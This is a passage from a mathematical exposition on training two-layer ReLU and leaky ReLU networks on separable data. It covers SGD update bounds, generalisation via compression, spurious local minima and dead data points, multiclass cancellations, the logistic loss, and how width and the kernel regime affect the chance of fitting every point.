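For small α, the count grows like 1/α, much more slowly than the bound. With a ReLU, the positive neurons are inactive from the start, and the first update on each point makes the negative neurons inactive on that point too. The output then stays at 0 and the loss at 1 on all 100 points.

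### From few updates to few test errors

Brutzkus and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a large network overfits, that is, fits the training points but does badly on new ones. They use a theorem of Soudry and Hoffer to show that if the network is wide enough that k is at least 2⌈n/(2d − 2)⌉, where ⌈·⌉ rounds up, it can reproduce any labels on almost any n points in d dimensions. Some weight settings with zero training loss therefore have arbitrarily bad test error.

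SGD avoids these settings because it makes so few updates. Its final weights depend only on the starting weights and the sequence of c points that caused non-zero updates. The other points didn't affect the weights, so they act like a test set on which the network makes no mistakes.

A rough calculation turns this into a bound. A fixed network with test error ε gets n − c independent points right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᶜ, which is at most e^(−ε(n − c)). There are about nᶜ possible sequences of c points, so the probability that any of them produces a misleadingly good network is at most about nᶜe^(−ε(n − c)). This is tiny once ε is well above c·ln(n)/(n − c). The theorem in the paper, which assumes n ≥ 2c, puts the test error below

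(8c/n) ln(n/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Since c is at most the bound on updates, the guarantee does not depend on the width. Wang and colleagues point out that it does not extend to ReLU networks, because plain SGD can fail to train them to a global minimum.

Even for leaky ReLU networks, the guarantee requires a lot of data. With c = 1,200 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 10% only at about 1.7 million training points.

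Brutzkus and colleagues also ran an experiment in the setting of the theorem. They used 4,000 MNIST images of the handwritten digits 3 and 5, which are linearly separable, with 3,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each image has 784 pixels. They trained only the first layer of leaky ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons, one image at a time, and averaged 40 runs for each width. All three widths reached a global minimum, as the theorem guarantees, and classified the test images well.

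With 3,000 training points and δ = 0.05, the compression bound is below 1 only if SGD makes at most 34 non-zero updates, so it guarantees nothing about test error for longer runs. SGD can still generalise well on separable data when the theory is too loose to explain it, as the experiment shows, though the experiment covers only one pair of digits.

### Other losses and full batches

The separating-direction argument also works when each step uses all the data. In *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024) train 2m neurons with output weights ±1 by gradient descent on the summed hinge loss. If the step size η is at most 1/(mn·max‖xᵢ‖²) and the starting weights are small, training reaches zero loss on any separable data set within C‖w*‖²/(ηα²m) steps, where C is a constant. At the largest allowed step size, the width cancels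 again, but the bound now depends on the number of training points n.

They also prove that the final weights have norm at most C‖w*‖/(α√m). Setting each neuron to a copy of w* or −w*, scaled so that the smallest y·f(x) is 1, gives weights of norm √2‖w*‖/((1 + α)√m). The norm that gradient descent reaches is therefore at most a constant divided by α times the norm of this simple solution.

They studied training data with some wrong labels. When the dimension is at least n, points drawn from their noise model are almost surely linearly independent, so any labelling of them is linearly separable. Gradient descent drives the loss to zero on the wrong labels too. Whether the network still predicts well depends on how strong the signal from the true class is. If it is weak enough, the test error is at least 1/8.

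The logistic loss is never exactly zero, so every draw changes the weights and a proof can't rely on bounding the number of non-zero updates. In *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021) instead have SGD pass repeatedly through the whole training set and bound the number of passes in which some point has a loss of at least ε. They prove that the average loss drops below ε within Cn⁴/ε² updates for any width and any step size, where C depends on α, ‖w*‖, the width and the starting weights. For 3,000 points and ε = 0.01, n⁴/ε² is about 8 × 10¹⁷, so the theorem shows that SGD succeeds but gives no realistic estimate of how long it takes.

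Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, obtain a much faster rate with full-batch gradient descent. For the exponential loss they use the step size η/L, where L is the current loss, so that the steps lengthen as the loss falls; the logistic loss has a similar rule. Their theorem covers the same leaky ReLU network, with the output divided by its width. From zero starting weights and with unit-length or shorter data, the smallest loss so far is at most

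exp(−α²η/(4‖w*‖²))

after ‖w*‖²/α steps. For ‖w*‖ = 10 and α = 0.5 that is 200 steps, and η = 16,000 brings the bound down to e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. The loss may rise and fall along the way. At α = 0.01 the number of steps is 10,000, so the dependence on α is 1/α here and not 1/α².

Zero loss on the whole distribution is impossible when the data are only approximately separable, but similar methods still bound the test error. In Frei, Cao and Gu (2021), *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, an adversary may flip some labels of a separable distribution. For a broad class of distributions, SGD on fresh examples finds a leaky ReLU network whose error is at most about the square root of the best linear classifier's error, again for any width and any starting weights.

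### Which solution training approaches

A separable data set has many zero-loss solutions, including some with very crooked boundaries. Sarussi and colleagues trained a network of 100 leaky ReLU neurons on points in the plane. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, the neurons gathered into two tight groups and the learned boundary was nearly straight. With a standard deviation of 30, they did not group and the boundary was visibly curved.

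The boundary is straight because the leaky ReLU is strictly increasing. Suppose all positive neurons share one weight vector and all negative neurons share another. Up to a positive factor, the output is then σ(a·x) − σ(b·x), where a and b are multiples of those two vectors. This difference is positive exactly when a·x > b·x, so the boundary is the hyperplane (a − b)·x = 0. Sarussi and colleagues prove that when the neurons only roughly agree, the boundary can bend only near this hyperplane. The argument does not carry over to the ReLU, which is not strictly increasing, because the output is zero wherever a·x and b·x are both negative.

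It is harder to determine whether training leads to such a grouping. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies this question for symmetric data with both layers training. *Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent* (Hashimoto, 2025) studies gradient descent with fixed output weights and identifies the limiting direction of the weights W exactly, under assumptions on the data. With the exponential loss, the weights grow without bound, but W divided by its length converges. Earlier proofs of this convergence for leaky ReLU networks covered only gradient flow.

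Hashimoto assumes that each data point has the form

x = yμ + z,

where the labels +1 and −1 are equally likely, μ is a fixed vector that carries the class signal, and z is noise independent of y. The theorem then requires the training points to satisfy one of two sets of conditions:

- **Positive correlation.** The signal outweighs the overlaps between noise vectors. If R is the length of the longest noise vector, θ₁ the largest absolute cosine between two noise vectors and θ₂ the largest between a noise vector and μ, the condition is ‖μ‖² ≥ 2θ₂‖μ‖R + θ₁R².
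- **Near orthogonality.** The signal is weak, with n‖μ‖² well below the squared length of the shortest noise vector, and the overlaps are so small that the data points are almost at right angles to one another.

Both cases also require starting weights that are small compared with the step size, and a step size that is small compared with the data. High-dimensional noise meets the overlap conditions with high probability, because independent random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The noise can be longer than the signal. For example, with ‖μ‖ = 5, R = 10 and both cosines at most 0.1, the positive-correlation condition becomes 25 ≥ 20, which holds.

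Under positive correlation, (yᵢxᵢ)·(yₖxₖ) ≥ 0 for every pair of training points. Each gradient descent step changes v_j yᵢ(w_j·xᵢ) by a sum over all training points k, where each term is (yᵢxᵢ)·(yₖxₖ) times a positive factor. No term is negative, so this quantity never decreases. The first step is large compared with the starting weights and makes it positive for every neuron and every point. From then on, neurons with v_j > 0 are active on exactly the +1 points, and neurons with v_j < 0 are active on exactly the −1 points.

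Once this pattern is fixed, every slope s_j on the training data is constant, so the network's outputs on that data are linear in W. Gradient descent then trains a linear classifier on a transformed data set. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the loss falls like 1/t and the direction of W converges to the one with the widest margin on the transformed data. All positive neurons approach one direction and all negative neurons another, so the limiting network has a linear decision boundary. In the near-orthogonal case the products can be slightly negative, but Hashimoto shows that the losses on different points stay within a constant factor of one another, which keeps the negative terms from outweighing the positive ones.

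Hashimoto also computes how well the limiting network classifies new points. For Gaussian noise with unit variance in each of p dimensions, the error depends on the ratio n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + p) and shrinks as this ratio grows. When n‖μ‖² is much larger than p, the ratio is close to ‖μ‖², so more training data barely reduces the error. When n‖μ‖² is much smaller than p, the ratio is close to n‖μ‖⁴/p, so more data reduces it more.

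These assumptions are much stronger than linear separability. The points (1, 3) and (1, −3), both with label +1, are separable by w* = (1, 0), but their inner product is −8 and they meet neither set of conditions. SGD with the hinge loss still reaches zero loss on them by the theorem of Brutzkus and colleagues. Hashimoto leaves open whether the weights converge in direction under gradient descent on separable data in general.

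## The bad local minima of ReLU networks and what they have in common

In 2017 Brutzkus and colleagues showed that their guarantee for leaky ReLU networks does not carry over to the ordinary ReLU. For every linearly separable data set, the hinge loss of a two-layer ReLU network has local minima at which at least half of the training points have a loss of 1. A year later Laurent and von Brecht proved that every bad critical point of this loss arises for the same reason, which is that no neuron that affects the output is active on some of the data points.

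### Building a bad minimum

The simplest version points all the neurons away from the larger class. Suppose that class has label +1, and take two neurons with output weights 1 and −1. Give them the input weights w = −w* and u = −3w*. On a +1 point, w*·x is at least 1, so both neurons are inactive, the output is 0 and the loss is 1. On a −1 point both are active, and the output is

w·x − u·x = 2(w*·x) ≤ −2,

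so y·f(x) is at least 2 and the loss is 0.

For example, let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.8, 0.6) have label +1, and let x₃ = (−1, 0) have label −1. The vector w* = (1.25, 0) separates them, and from it the construction gives w = (−1.25, 0) and u = (−3.75, 0). The construction works with any separating vector, not only the shortest one, (1, ⅓).

| Point | Label | w·x | u·x | Output | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
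| x₁ | +1 | −1.25 | −3.75 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | −1 | 1.25 | 3.75 | −2.5 | 0 |

The average loss is 2/3, and no small change of the weights lowers it. All three points have length 1, so changing w by less than 1 in length cannot make it active on x₁ or x₂, and u would need an even larger change. The output on x₃ is −2.5 and can rise by at most the sum of the lengths of the changes in w and u. If the change in the vector (w, u) has length less than 1, that sum is below 1.42, so x₃ keeps zero loss and the average stays at exactly 2/3.

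SGD started here never moves, because no neuron is active on x₁ or x₂ and the loss on x₃ is already zero. Training the output weights as well does not help, because the network outputs zero on x₁ and x₂ whatever those weights are.

A path still leads out of this minimum without ever increasing the loss. If u stays fixed and w moves along the straight line from −w* to w*, the loss stays at 2/3 until w reaches zero, then falls steadily to 0 as w becomes active on x₁ and x₂. Gradient descent fails to find this path because the minimum lies on a plateau, where the gradient is zero.

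Brutzkus and colleagues prove the general result with a similar construction. They pick any vector ŵ that is not orthogonal to any data point and flip its sign if necessary so that at least half of the points have ŵ·x < 0. Each of the k positive neurons gets the input weights cŵ + w*, and each of the k negative neurons gets cŵ − w*, where c is large enough that the sign of ŵ·x decides which neurons are active. Points with ŵ·x < 0 then activate no neurons and have a loss of 1. The other points activate every neuron, so the cŵ terms cancel, the output is 2k(w*·x), and the loss is zero. The example is the case ŵ = −w* and c = 2.

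The loss at such a minimum is at least ½, rather than strictly above ½ as in the printed theorem. If the data are a point x labelled +1 and its opposite −x labelled −1, every ŵ leaves exactly one of them on the negative side, and the loss is exactly ½.

The construction works at any width, so adding neurons does not remove these minima, though it changes how often random starting weights lead to one. Multiplying w and u by any number above 1 keeps the inactive neurons inactive and the solved points solved, so the minima are not isolated and the bad region extends to infinity. Wang and colleagues conclude that there are in general infinitely many bad critical points, including minima, maxima and saddle points. A setting on a plateau is both a local minimum and a local maximum.

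### What biases change

Many networks add a trainable constant b_j, called a bias, to each neuron's input. With biases, every neuron can be inactive on every data point, which happens if b_j is below −|w_j·x| for every neuron j and data point x. The network then outputs the same constant on all the data, and a small change of the weights does not alter this. This can happen with any finite data set, separable or not, and with any labels and any width. Laurent and von Brecht illustrate such a minimum, at which the network classifies no point correctly.

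Without biases, some data sets rule this out. In the example, x₃ = −x₁, so a neuron that is inactive on one of these points is active on the other, unless its input is zero on both.

A trainable constant c added to the network's output helps more. At the bad minimum in the table, c receives a gradient from x₁ and x₂ even though the neurons do not. It rises from 0 to 1, which brings the loss on both points to zero, and the loss on x₃ stays at zero because the output there is then −1.5. But c does not help if the hidden biases have made every neuron inactive on every point. In that case c settles at 1, the value that suits the larger class, and x₃ has a loss of 2, so the average loss is again 2/3.

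### Flat and sharp minima

Laurent and von Brecht describe a ReLU network with the hinge loss in terms of on–off switches. For each data point, each neuron is active or inactive, and the hinge is at zero or on its slope. They divide the space of weights into cells within which no switch changes. The three points and two neurons above give nine switches (six for the neurons and three for the hinge), and therefore at most 2⁹ = 512 cells. The boundaries between cells, where some ReLU or hinge is exactly at its kink, have zero volume.

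Inside a cell the loss has a simple formula. For a two-layer network without biases it is

L = (number of unsolved points)/n − Σⱼ v_j (a_j·w_j),

where an unsolved point is one with positive loss and a_j is a vector that stays constant throughout the cell. It is the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the unsolved points on which neuron j is active, divided by n. The loss is linear in the input weights if the output weights stay fixed, and linear in the output weights if the input weights stay fixed. Laurent and von Brecht call this structure multilinear and prove that it holds for networks of any depth.

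A multilinear function cannot curve upwards in every direction. Its second derivative with respect to any single weight is zero, so the diagonal of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is zero and its eigenvalues add up to zero. Wherever the Hessian is not zero, it therefore has both a positive and a negative eigenvalue. For one neuron and the point x = 1 with label +1, the loss is 1 − vw while w is positive and vw is below 1. At v = w = ½, the loss curves up if v rises while w falls, and curves down if both rise.

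It follows that the interior of a cell contains no local minimum unless the loss is constant on the whole cell. Functions whose second derivatives add up to zero are called harmonic, and their value at the centre of a small ball equals their average over the ball. If the value changes at all, it must be lower somewhere nearby. So local minima come in two kinds:

- **Flat** minima lie in a cell of constant loss or on the edge of one.
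- **Sharp** minima lie on a boundary between cells and touch no cell of constant loss.

The Hessian is zero at a local minimum inside a flat cell and does not exist at a sharp local minimum. Second derivatives therefore give an optimization method no information at either kind of minimum.

Every sharp minimum has positive loss, for both ReLU and leaky ReLU. Suppose the loss is zero at some setting of the parameters. Multiplying the output weights by a number slightly above 1 makes every y·f(x) greater than 1, and raising the hidden biases by tiny amounts then moves every neuron off its kink. The new setting can be as close to the old one as desired, and it is in the interior of a cell where the loss is zero throughout, so the old setting is flat. If a network can reach zero loss, all its sharp minima are therefore spurious.

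The converse, that flat minima have zero loss, needs a leaky ReLU. A cell can then be flat at a positive loss only if the gradient contributions from the unsolved points cancel exactly for every neuron. Laurent and von Brecht show that this requires a coincidence in the data, such as the same point appearing twice with opposite labels, which has probability zero when the data are drawn from a continuous distribution. In a two-layer network, this cancellation cannot happen on linearly separable data with two classes. With a ReLU, a cell can be flat at a positive loss without any cancellation, because the unsolved points may contribute no gradient. The minimum in the table, for example, is flat and has a loss of 2/3.

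### Why an unsolved point must be dead

A data point is dead if every neuron with a non-zero output weight outputs zero on it. Laurent and von Brecht prove that, for a two-layer ReLU network with the hinge loss on separable data, every data point with non-zero loss is dead at every critical point. Applying the separating-direction argument to one neuron at a time gives a short proof.

Away from the kinks, the downhill direction for neuron j is

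−∂L/∂w_j = (v_j/n) Σᵢ s_ij yᵢxᵢ,

where the sum runs over the unsolved points, and s_ij is 1 if neuron j is active on xᵢ and 0 if not. Its inner product with w* is

(v_j/n) Σᵢ s_ij yᵢ(w*·xᵢ).

Each yᵢ(w*·xᵢ) is at least 1, so no term in the sum is negative, and each active unsolved point contributes at least 1. If neuron j is active on p_j unsolved points, then

‖∂L/∂w_j‖ ≥ |v_j| p_j/(n‖w*‖).

At a critical point the left side is zero, so v_j = 0 or p_j = 0 for every neuron j. Therefore no neuron with a non-zero output weight is active on an unsolved point.

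A critical point can also lie at a kink, on the boundary between cells, where some weighted average of the gradients in the neighbouring cells is zero. If xᵢ has positive loss and w_j·xᵢ is positive, both remain true in every neighbouring cell. Then xᵢ contributes at least 1 to the sum in each cell, and no other data point contributes a negative amount, so no weighted average of the gradients can be zero. Therefore w_j·xᵢ ≤ 0 whenever xᵢ has positive loss. The same proof covers hidden biases, because a bias is an input weight on a coordinate that always equals 1.

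Laurent and von Brecht argue that if nonzero contributions to a neuron's gradient cancelled, a weighted average of +1 points would equal a weighted average of −1 points. That is impossible when a hyperplane separates the two classes.

In a network without an output bias, a dead point has output 0 and hinge loss exactly 1, so the loss at any critical point is the fraction of points that are dead. With three training points it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Here are four local minima for the example data, again with output weights 1 and −1:

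| w | u | Dead points | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.25, 0) | (−3.75, 0) | x₁ and x₂ | 2/3 |
| (3.75, 0) | (1.25, 0) | x₃ | 1/3 |
| (2, −4) | (−2, 0) | x₂ | 1/3 |
| (1.25, 0) | (−1.25, 0) | none | 0 |

A partial converse also holds. If each data point is either solved or gives every neuron a strictly negative input, the weights are at a local minimum. A small change in the weights leaves the loss on each unsolved point at 1, and the loss on each solved point is already 0, so it can't decrease.

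The theorem depends on the hinge loss. Under the square loss, treated below, there are bad minima with other causes. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) constructs such minima whenever a linear model cannot fit the data exactly, and *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) finds them at every width for one teacher network.

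### Dead points, dead neurons and points that recover

Practitioners talk about dead neurons more often than dead data points. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a neuron inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays that way. In a table of neuron outputs with a row for each data point and a column for each neuron, a dead neuron is a column of zeros and a dead data point is a row of zeros. At the bad minimum with loss 2/3, two of the three data points are dead, but neither neuron is, since both are active on x₃. A wide network can have hundreds of dead neurons and still have zero loss if the remaining neurons fit every point.

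*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) uses a notion close to the one here. It defines an input as dead at a layer if the layer's output there has zero derivative with respect to all the layer's weights. A layer's dead inputs form a possibly empty convex region, the intersection of one half-space per neuron. At the bad minimum in the example, this region is the half-plane to the right of the vertical axis, and it contains both +1 points.

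Changing the optimiser does not restore a missing gradient. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that inactive neurons receive zero gradients, and that both SGD and Adam, a variant of SGD that rescales each coordinate of the gradient, fail to converge to global minimizers when training deep networks.

A point that is dead at the start of training may not stay dead, because other points can move a neuron until it becomes active on that point. Suppose gradient flow on the same three points starts at w = (−a, 0) and u = (−b, 0), with a and b positive. Both neurons are inactive on x₁ and x₂, so only x₃ can move them. On x₃, y·f(x) starts at b − a. If this is below 1, x₃ moves w to the right and u to the left at the same speed until either y·f(x₃) reaches 1 or w reaches zero.

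Each neuron must move (1 + a − b)/2 to solve x₃, and w reaches zero after moving a. So w reaches zero before x₃ is solved exactly when a + b < 1. Then w becomes active on x₁ and x₂, and training reaches zero loss. If a + b > 1, x₃ is solved too early (or was solved from the start), the neurons stop, and x₁ and x₂ remain dead. Small starting weights help here because they leave more of x₃ to fit, and fitting it happens to move w in the right direction.

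### Leaky ReLU networks with both layers trained

The convergence theorem for leaky ReLU networks assumes that the output weights are fixed. Laurent and von Brecht studied the case where both layers train and the network also has hidden and output biases. They found that, on separable data, every critical point is either a global minimum or has all its output weights equal to zero.

The one-neuron argument above also explains this. Every unsolved point contributes to the gradient of a leaky ReLU neuron with non-zero output weight, so one such neuron is enough to rule out a bad critical point.

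If all the output weights are zero, the network outputs a constant c. Unless c is 1 or −1, this cannot be a local minimum, because, as in sigmoid networks, giving a neuron a small output weight and shifting its input weights along w* lowers the loss. The argument fails in the two exceptions because every point in one class lies exactly at the kink of the hinge loss. Laurent and von Brecht prove that if the two classes have equal total weight in the loss, these two cases are not local minima either, and every local minimum is global.

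Without the condition on class weights, a leaky ReLU network can have spurious local minima. Take the three example points again, each with weight 1/3, and a single leaky ReLU neuron with α = 0.5, input weights (1, −4), output weight v = 0 and c = 1. The two +1 points have zero loss and x₃ has a loss of 2, so the average is 2/3. The neuron's outputs on x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, −0.8 and −0.5. Since −0.5 lies between the other two, the network's output on x₃ is a weighted average of its outputs on x₁ and x₂, and this remains true after any small change of v, c or the input weights. Lowering the output on x₃ therefore lowers it by at least as much on x₁ or x₂, and that point's loss rises by at least as much as x₃'s falls. The setting is therefore a local minimum, and it is spurious because the same one-neuron network can reach zero loss with input weights w* and suitable v and c.

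If x₃ had as much weight as x₁ and x₂ together, c could fall from 1 to 0.9 without changing the loss, and raising v would then lower the loss. The bad minimum also disappears if the network has no output bias, because c is then fixed at 0. In that case every local minimum of the leaky ReLU network is global, whatever the class weights.

Spurious minima of the kind in the first table exist at α = 0 but not at any positive α. For small α, however, the time to leave the plateau grows like 1/α, as does the number of SGD updates from an unfavourable start. If gradient flow trains the input weights starting from the values in the first table, w becomes active on x₂ after about 17 units of time for α = 0.1 and about 167 for α = 0.01.

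In *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018) study smooth activations. They show that on separable data every local minimum has zero training error if σ has positive slope everywhere and the hinge is replaced with a smooth version, such as a power of max(0, 1 − yf). This holds even if the hidden layer has a single neuron, and the output of an arbitrary second network may be added to that of the hidden layer. They also show that the result can fail for the ReLU, whose slope is sometimes zero, and for the quadratic activation z², whose slope changes sign, so that different points' contributions to the gradient can cancel.

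The softplus ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth approximation to the ReLU, meets their condition. But its slope at z = −10 is about 0.00005, so a point that gives every neuron a large negative input is almost dead, and training can be as slow there as on the flat parts of a sigmoid.

### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, a network has one output per class, and all the outputs share the hidden layer. Laurent and von Brecht found that in this setting, unsolved points need not be dead at a critical point. In their four-class example, training can settle in a spurious local minimum even though neurons are active on the unsolved points.

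This happens because different classes can push a shared neuron in directions that cancel. For example, suppose three classes have one point each, at p₁ = (1, 0), p₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and p₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), the corners of an equilateral triangle. Output r should be at least 1 on pᵣ and at most −1 on the other two points, and a hinge loss penalises any shortfall. The loss for output r gives pᵣ weight ½ and each of the other points weight ¼. The network has one hidden neuron with zero input weights and a bias of 1, so it is active everywhere, and its output weight to each of the three outputs is ½.

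Every output is then ½ on every point, and every hinge term is positive. The loss for output r pushes the neuron's input weights along pᵣ with strength 3/8, and the three pushes cancel because p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 0. The pushes on the bias and output weights are also zero, because the +1 and −1 targets have equal weight for each output. The network is therefore at a critical point where the neuron is active on every point but no point has zero loss. With only one output, nothing would cancel the push along p₁.

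Laurent and von Brecht propose a training objective in which each class gets its own copy of the hidden weights and a penalty of strength γ > 0 pulls the copies towards their mean. They prove that, however small γ is, all the copies are identical at every critical point of this objective, and each class's loss is separately at a critical point. In the triangle example, each copy r now moves separately along pᵣ, so the old critical point disappears.

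In the proof for one hidden layer, scaling the input weights and biases of a class's copy has the same effect on its hidden-layer contribution as scaling the output weights. The output weights are not penalized, so at a critical point scaling them does not change the loss to first order. Scaling a copy therefore does not change the penalty to first order either, so the squared length of each copy must equal its inner product with the average of the other copies. For the longest copy, this is possible only if all the others are equal to it.

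The two-class results then apply to each output separately. With a leaky ReLU, a critical point is a global minimum if every output has at least one non-zero output weight. With a ReLU, an unsolved data point for output r is one on which every neuron connected to that output is inactive. The modified objective therefore removes the cancellation between classes but still allows these unsolved data points.

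### The logistic loss

The logistic loss is positive at all finite weights, so a training point's contribution to the gradient of the neurons active on it shrinks but never reaches zero. The argument for dead points therefore applies to every training point, so all of them must be dead at a critical point.

This is possible if the network has hidden biases, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per point when the output is zero. In the example without biases, it is impossible as long as the output weights are fixed at 1 and −1. A slight change makes any neuron active on x₁ or on x₃ = −x₁, and its gradient has the same direction for both points. So the bad minimum with hinge loss 2/3 is not even a critical point under the logistic loss.

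Gradient flow leaves it very slowly, however. x₁ and x₂ still contribute no gradient, so only the small gradient from x₃ moves the neurons. With the loss averaged over the three points, w reaches zero after about 208 units of time. Then x₁ and x₂ activate the neurons again, and the loss goes to zero. If both weight vectors start three times as long, w takes about 4.9 million units to reach zero, because the gradient from a well-classified point shrinks exponentially with the network's output at that point.

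In other data sets the dead points never recover. Let the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have label +1, and start the positive neuron at w = (1, −1) and the negative neuron at u = (−1, −1). Both neurons are inactive on (0, 1). The point (1, 0) keeps increasing the first coordinate of w, but w·(0, 1) stays at −1. The average loss keeps falling but approaches ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 instead of zero. There is no local minimum along the way, and the weights grow without bound, as in the two-point example of Wittner and Denker. Whether a dead point recovers depends on whether the other points push some neuron towards it.

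When every point is dead, there is no push left at all. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, study this case exactly for a network with input weights w and −w, a shared hidden bias b and an output bias g:

f(x) = σ(wx + b) + σ(−wx + b) + g.

The data are the numbers −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1, which no linear classifier separates, though the network can. If b ≤ −|w|, both neurons output zero on all three points, so w and b have zero gradient. Gradient descent that enters this region therefore never leaves it and can change only g. The smallest total loss over the three points in this region is ln(27/4) ≈ 1.91, at g = ln 2.

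Gradient descent can also enter the dead region from outside. Every perfect classifier lies where |w| > |b|, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent started there either stays there forever or takes too large a step and jumps into the dead region. Step sizes of at most |w|/2 prevent this jump, as do step sizes of at most 1 if 2g < |w| + b at the start. With a constant step size η that satisfies either condition from the start, the loss falls to zero like 5/(ηt) after t steps.

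## Network width and the chance of losing a data point

In 2017 Brutzkus and colleagues also asked whether extra neurons help a ReLU network that can get stuck, and answered this for one simple data set where the chance of failure has an exact formula. When that set has 1,000 points, SGD almost always fails with 14 neurons and almost always succeeds with 36. For separable data in general, the known guarantees require far more neurons or much larger starting weights.

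### Orthogonal points

Brutzkus and colleagues reuse the data from their lower bound on the number of updates, which are d points at the unit vectors e₁, …, e_d, all with label +1. The set-up is also the same, except that the neurons are ReLUs, k with output weight 1 and k with output weight −1, and the input weights start at independent random values that are as likely to be positive as negative.

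A neuron's input on e_j is the j-th coordinate of its input weights, and an update on e_j changes only that coordinate. If the neuron has output weight 1 and the coordinate starts positive, every update on e_j adds η to it, so it stays positive. If the coordinate starts negative, the neuron is inactive on e_j and the coordinate never changes. A neuron with output weight 1 therefore stays active on exactly the points where it was active at the start.

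A point is lost if no positive neuron is active on it at the start. Its loss never falls below 1 and it ends up dead, as all the points did from the unfavourable start at α = 0. On every other point, SGD raises the output until it reaches 1. Training therefore reaches zero loss exactly when no point is lost.

Each positive neuron is inactive on e_j with probability ½, so the point is lost with probability 2^(−k). The coordinates are independent, so all d points survive with probability

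(1 − 2^(−k))^d.

For d = 1,000 the formula gives these values:

| k | Chance of reaching zero loss | Expected number of lost points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.04% | 7.8 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.98 |
| 14 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 17 | 99.2% | 0.008 |
| 18 | 99.6% | 0.004 |

Brutzkus and colleagues show that training fails with probability at least 1 − δ if k ≤ log₂(d/ln(1/δ)), and succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if k ≥ log₂(2d/δ). With d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, training fails for k ≤ 7 and succeeds for k ≥ 18, each with probability at least 99%. Their proof needs only k ≥ log₂(d/δ), so k = 17 is enough. When training succeeds, it takes at most about d·max(C, 1)/η updates, where C is the largest possible size of a starting coordinate.

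Each lost point ends with a loss of 1, so the average loss is small, settling near 0.008 at k = 7. But for a fixed k, the chance of reaching zero loss falls exponentially with d. At k = 7 and d = 10,000 it is about 10⁻³⁴.

When data points are not orthogonal, training on one can activate or deactivate neurons on another, so the number of neurons active on a point at the start does not determine whether that point is lost.

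### The kernel regime

If neurons hardly move during training, they cannot lose many points, whatever the data look like. Very wide networks achieve this. The usual analysis takes m neurons, scales the output by 1/√m and trains only the input weights:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_s σ(w_s·x).

The output signs a_s are random and fixed, and the coordinates of w_s start as independent Gaussians with variance 1. For a point x of length 1, the inputs w_s·x then have a typical size of 1, and about half of the neurons are active.

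Moving every neuron by a distance r can change the output by up to about √m·r. A fixed change in the output therefore needs only an r of order 1/√m. A neuron can switch on or off at x only if |w_s·x| was at most r at the start, which holds for a fraction of about 0.8r of the neurons. As m grows, this fraction shrinks, and the network behaves more and more like a linear model with fixed slopes.

In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler described the infinitely wide limit with a function they called the neural tangent kernel. For input weights alone, its value on two points is their inner product times the probability that a random neuron is active on both:

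K(x, x′) = (x·x′)(π − θ)/(2π),

where θ is the angle between x and x′.

Simon Du and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to prove that wide ReLU networks reach zero square loss. Let r be the vector of the n differences between output and target, and let K also stand for the n × n matrix of kernel values on the training points. If the slopes stay fixed, r changes at the rate −Kr under gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors. The loss then falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. This holds for any labels, and λ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

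According to Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, Du's theorem requires a width of order n⁶/λ⁴, which Song and Yang reduced to n⁴/λ⁴ in 2019. Munteanu and colleagues' own result requires n²/λ².

For classification, λ can be a misleading measure of difficulty. Two unit vectors at an angle of 0.001 radians, both with label +1, are trivial to classify because their margin is almost 1. But the two rows of the kernel matrix are nearly equal, so λ is only about 0.00016, and 1/λ⁴ is more than 10¹⁵. The bound is this large because fitting two arbitrary targets at nearly the same input is hard, but classifying these two points doesn't require that.

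### From the linear margin to the kernel margin

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, replaced λ with a margin and the square loss with the logistic loss. They assign to each possible starting weight w a direction v(w) of length at most 1, in which a neuron with output sign +1 should move. A neuron with sign −1 moves the opposite way. The data have kernel margin κ if some choice of directions gives

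yᵢ E[v(w)·xᵢ 1(w·xᵢ > 0)] ≥ κ for every i,

where E is the average over random w, and 1(·) equals 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. In words, moving all the neurons in their assigned directions raises y·f(x) on every training point.

For linearly separable data, one direction works for all neurons. Suppose the points have length 1 and margin γ = 1/‖w*‖, and let u = γw* be the unit vector along w*, so that yᵢ(u·xᵢ) ≥ γ. Setting v(w) = u for every w gives

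yᵢ E[u·xᵢ 1(w·xᵢ > 0)] = yᵢ(u·xᵢ) · P(w·xᵢ > 0) ≥ γ/2,

because a random neuron is active on any given point half the time. Every linearly separable data set of unit vectors therefore has a kernel margin of at least γ/2.

Ji and Telgarsky prove that a positive kernel margin is enough for gradient descent to succeed. Write A = √(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε) for a target loss ε. If the width is at least

m = 65,536 A²/κ⁸

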